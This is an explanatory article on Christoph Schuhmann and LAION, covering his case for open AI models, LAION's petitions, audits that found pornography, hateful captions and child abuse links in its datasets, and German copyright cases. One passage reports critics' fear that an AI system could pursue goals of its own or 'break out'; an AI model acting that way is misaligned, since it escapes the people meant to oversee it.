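Schuhmann's biggest fear about AI is that a few companies will control it. In the Gulf News profile he said he had understood this danger "instantly" when DALL-E appeared. He explained it most fully to Altitude Accelerator in November 2023, saying that if only five or six companies offered the best models, everybody's data would go to them and everybody would depend on their goodwill. Users would also have to trust each company's safety team, and he doubted that any one team could be better than all the safety researchers outside it. A company's AI assistant might help people become kinder while quietly steering them towards the company's products. He would rather people ran assistants on their own computers and chose the assistants' values themselves.

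He said the argument over openness comes down to beliefs about human nature. Someone who thinks mistakes usually do more harm than good will want control above all. Schuhmann thinks most people are decent, if "maybe not angels", and learn from most of their mistakes. He also thinks nobody can foresee next year's risks, so he would rather give people powerful tools and let them respond than write rules against today's risks.

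He also thinks slowing down would fail because China and Russia would carry on if the US and the EU stopped their research. In an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, he predicted that firms like OpenAI would also keep doing research, even if they couldn't release the results as a new model.

The point about China is in tension with open release. Publishing everything cannot preserve a Western lead, because Chinese developers can download an open model as easily as anyone else. It might stop anyone from getting far ahead, which seems closer to what Schuhmann wants. He told Altitude Accelerator that he would like to see public AI institutions in several parts of the world, even in China.

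His main objection to regulation is that only large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules. He also thinks ordinary law already covers much of the harm. He says Geoffrey Hinton argued in a lecture that people who pass off AI-generated content as real should face punishments like those for counterfeiting money. Schuhmann replied that many culprits would be schoolchildren playing jokes and that catching them would take an internet police force. He thinks someone who uses a fake voice to steal money should get the same sentence as any other fraudster.

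### What LAION asked governments to do

Schuhmann wants governments to build large models themselves and share them. On 29 March 2023, amid calls for a pause in AI development, *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a publicly funded international computing centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would have at least 100,000 accelerators (the chips that train AI models), about 27 times as many as the JUWELS Booster supercomputer at Jülich. Experts would run the centre under the oversight of democratically elected institutions, publish its models and give researchers access to the training data.

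A month later Schuhmann told Smith that a suitable supercomputer would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. He wanted politicians and scientists to elect a board of professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses. The board would quickly decide who could use the machine, and users would have to pass "basic security checks".

The plan was more cautious than his remarks about regulation might suggest. It included safety laboratories, with graded security levels like those in biology, where experts would study dangerous developments under rules set by democratic institutions. Schuhmann and his colleagues did not say whether a laboratory could refuse to publish a model that turned out to be dangerous, which critics of open release would probably want to know first.

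The petition collected 3,627 signatures, few for a proposal addressed to the EU and four national governments. It is unclear whether any government received it. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) has a notice that the petitioner did not submit it, but also gives a submission date of 1 June 2023. The wording there is blunter than on LAION's own site. The openPetition version calls a slowdown "misguided" and names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as monopolists, whereas LAION's version has "understandable but untenable" and mentions GPT-4 but names no companies.

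LAION's next appeal had more prominent support. On 28 April 2023, according to LAION's *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (2023), the association wrote to the European Parliament about the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* contains three requests:

- Open-source researchers should be able to comply with the Act without unreasonable effort. Where appropriate, open models should be exempt from rules designed for closed services such as ChatGPT.
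- The rules should depend on a model's actual risk, so that small or specialised models do not face the same requirements as the most powerful ones.
- The EU should build large public computing facilities, where researchers could also test the highest-risk systems under strict security.

The letter's supporters included ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers; the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies; and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, two pioneers of neural networks. LAION signed the letter as an association, and the letter's tone differs from Schuhmann's. LAION says there that it champions AI oversight, but seven months later Schuhmann told Altitude Accelerator that he didn't think "we need much more regulation".

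### Misuse and catastrophe

A critic can agree that most people are decent and still oppose releasing powerful models, because a few people may be able to do enormous damage with them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous user or change the model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards.

Other critics think the main danger is the AI itself. A commenter on openPetition called continued progress catastrophic and said, without citing a source, that half of machine-learning researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. If these critics are right, users' good intentions offer little protection, because even a well-meaning person could run a system with goals of its own.

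Schuhmann told Smith that he was less concerned about AI "breaking out" than about disruption at work and the power of large companies. Smith asked whether answering powerful AI with more AI was like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann said that weapons exist to cause damage, while AI is more like a magic wand, which most people would use for good. He pointed to the alarm over computer viruses in the 1990s and said that viruses did not overwhelm the internet because most users have a strong interest in keeping it safe.

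The comparison with viruses works only where defenders can keep up with attackers. A software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers, but nobody can do the same for a person whose face appears in a faked sexual image. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, an earlier study with the child-safety group Thorn found that open-source image models made it possible to produce realistic imagery of child sexual exploitation. Stability AI has said that the versions of Stable Diffusion it hosts filter out such requests and results, but someone running a downloaded copy can remove the filters. Wide access has given abusers a new tool, and other users' good intentions do not protect the victims.

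That evidence is about misuse and is of little use in judging the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Schuhmann's best argument about that risk is about the harm delay could cause. He asked Smith to imagine an AI that could cure cancer within five years but had a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster. He said he could not decide alone whether to release it and that there had to be a democratic process.

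Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the percentage, as rough arithmetic shows. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a complete cure that came three years earlier might save 30 million lives. A 0.001% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80,000 deaths on average. At the commenter's 10%, the average is 800 million. The average deaths equal the lives saved at just under 0.4%, and nobody knows how to measure the real risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

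The example also overstates the importance of openness, because a company could use a private model to find a cure and publish only the cure. Schuhmann would probably answer that the treatment must also be cheap, since he told Altitude Accelerator that he wanted AI's medical benefits to reach every teacher and supermarket cashier. But that is an argument about the price of medicine, which governments can lower in other ways.

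### What auditors found in the data

Researchers began to find disturbing material in LAION's data within weeks of the first big release. In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed harmless words such as "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" into LAION's search page. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that these searches brought up pornography, and that some of the results showed sexual violence.

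The search tool might have favoured such pictures, so the team also searched the captions of all 413 million pairs directly for three words that had given bad results. They then counted how many matches also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or web address.

| Word in caption | Matches | With one of the seven terms | Of these, labelled "NSFW" by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
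| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 164 of 11,782 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 273 of 2,761 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 918 of 10,658 |

The searches leave no doubt that the dataset contained violent and degrading pictures, but the percentages are weak evidence of how common pornography was, because the word check was crude. If it counted letters inside longer words, then "photo" matched "hot" and "Essex" matched "sex", and many of the pictures may have been harmless. Birhane and colleagues wrote that the job needed much more sophisticated methods. For the same reason, the last column is weak evidence that LAION's software, which was supposed to label sexual pictures "NSFW" ("not safe for work"), missed nearly all of them.

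Two years later Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset had a higher proportion of hateful text. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. A language program gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The team counted a caption as bad if any score exceeded 0.5.

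The rate rose 15%, from 0.298% of captions to 0.344%. The researchers reported a more cautious 12%, comparing the top of the likely range for the small dataset with the bottom of the range for the large one. They estimated that about 8 million pairs in the whole English part would fail the test. Removing pictures that LAION's software rated unsafe did not solve the problem, because some vicious captions accompanied inoffensive pictures.

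The samples were large enough that the difference in scores is very unlikely to be chance, but whether dataset size caused it is less certain. LAION had also filtered the larger dataset less strictly with CLIP, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. They also used only one language program. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan.

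In the Gulf News profile, Schuhmann said LAION could have removed violent pictures from the dataset but kept them to help researchers develop software that detects violence. He had consulted lawyers and run an automated filter for illegal content. He said he knew of no child nudity in the dataset, although he had not reviewed it in great depth, and promised to remove links to any such images as soon as someone reported them.

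### Child abuse material and Re-LAION-5B

Eight months after that profile, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, showed how much the filter had missed. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the links in LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He sent addresses that LAION's own software had rated unsafe to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches, so the Stanford team never had to view the pictures. Thiel then searched for similar pictures nearby in the dataset.

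404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected cases, or about one in every 1.8 million entries. Of these, 1,008 were externally validated. Thiel considered the total a significant undercount because fingerprint lists are incomplete and many of the links no longer worked.

People at LAION had known that this was possible. In 2021 Richard Vencu wrote on Discord that the group had tried to eliminate illegal pictures but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a caption in LAION-5B that appeared to refer to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later, in March 2023, that the link was dead and that they had removed it. This suggests that waiting for reports was a poor way to find abuse images, though it doesn't show that Schuhmann knew of any when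 he spoke to the reporter in April.

Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have checked its links against fingerprint lists before releasing them, and that it did not appear to have consulted child-safety experts about its original filters. He also told Fortune (2023) that many AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market" because of competition.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) stressed that it had published only links and had developed "rigorous filters" for illegal content. When it released the cleaned Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) acknowledged that even the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own, and recommended the fingerprint lists that Thiel had said LAION should have used.

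For the new version, LAION obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 validated ones. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. A broader filter then removed about 65 million pairs that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious words. Re-LAION-5B still has 5.5 billion pairs, and users must now give their affiliation before downloading it. A second version leaves out most other sexual content.

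LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse material known to its partners, many of which were probably dead already. That seems too confident, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or re-saves a picture. PhotoDNA can often recognise the altered copy. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied had a match. The broader filter may well have caught many of the remaining pictures, but a count of exact matches cannot establish an upper limit.

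LAION also could not remove the illegal links from copies that other people had already downloaded. Offenders might even have found those links by comparing the old and new versions. LAION answered that the illegal links it removed are hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones.

LAION also complained that it had learned of the study from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the data sooner. But the dataset had been available since March 2022, and the complaint concerns only the last few weeks of that time.

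The affair gives both sides good evidence. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because it was public, unlike the data used to train OpenAI's models. Birhane and colleagues, among LAION's sharpest critics, call open access essential for audits and regret that so many organisations refuse it. They also point out that collecting a huge dataset takes far less work than auditing one. LAION left much of the checking to outsiders with few resources, and by the time they checked it, thousands of people had the data.

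### Consent and copyright

A clean dataset would still contain the work of millions of people who never agreed to be in it. Abeba Birhane, who led both audits, said in the Gulf News profile that the field had developed "a sense of entitlement" to whatever is on the web. Schuhmann, according to the profile, considers anything freely available online fair game. He compared LAION to a small research boat taking samples from a tsunami of information. LAION offers a form for removal requests, but people first have to discover that their pictures are there.

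The German photographer Robert Kneschke is suing LAION e.V., not Schuhmann personally, for an injunction over one photograph. In 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of the photograph from a stock-photo agency's website to check it against its caption for LAION-5B. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, banned bots from its site.

German copyright law has two exceptions that might cover this:

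- Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis to obtain information. Copyright owners can opt out, but for works online they must do so in machine-readable form.
- Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for text and data mining in scientific research.

Hamburg's regional court dismissed the suit on 27 September 2024 under section 60d. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the judges accepted that building a free dataset for researchers could count as research, even though companies could use it too. They did not decide whether section 44b applied, but thought an opt-out in ordinary language would generally be enough.

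The higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, going further than the lower court by holding that both exceptions covered the download. It reasoned that checking whether a picture matches its caption produces information, so it counts as data mining whether or not anyone later trains a model. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the judges also found that Kneschke had not shown that machines could read the agency's ban in 2021. They saw no undue harm to his interests.

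These rulings support LAION's conduct but not all of Schuhmann's "fair game" view. Section 44b lets copyright owners opt out, and a company that trains commercial models cannot rely on section 60d. The rulings also concern only copyright, so they do not resolve Birhane's objection that nobody asked the people in the pictures.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so LAION needs an exception to justify it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports. Kneschke's argument looks weak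 when the project is considered as a whole, since LAION repeated the comparison billions of times.

Koch said his court would have to consult the EU's Court of Justice if the case raised unresolved questions of European law. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German judges as "poised" to do so.

The EU court may soon provide some guidance in another case, a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google. Szpunar advised the court on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He thought the questions about AI training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he discussed them anyway. In his view, the EU's general exception for text and data mining, on which section 44b is based, normally covers training. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that developers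 must still have lawful access and cannot collect material from obvious pirate sites. The court often follows such advice but does not have to.

The German court has not yet ruled on Kneschke's appeal. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the court's decision. The judges may send questions to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg that day instead of giving a final judgment, in which case Kneschke and LAION will have to wait for the answers.
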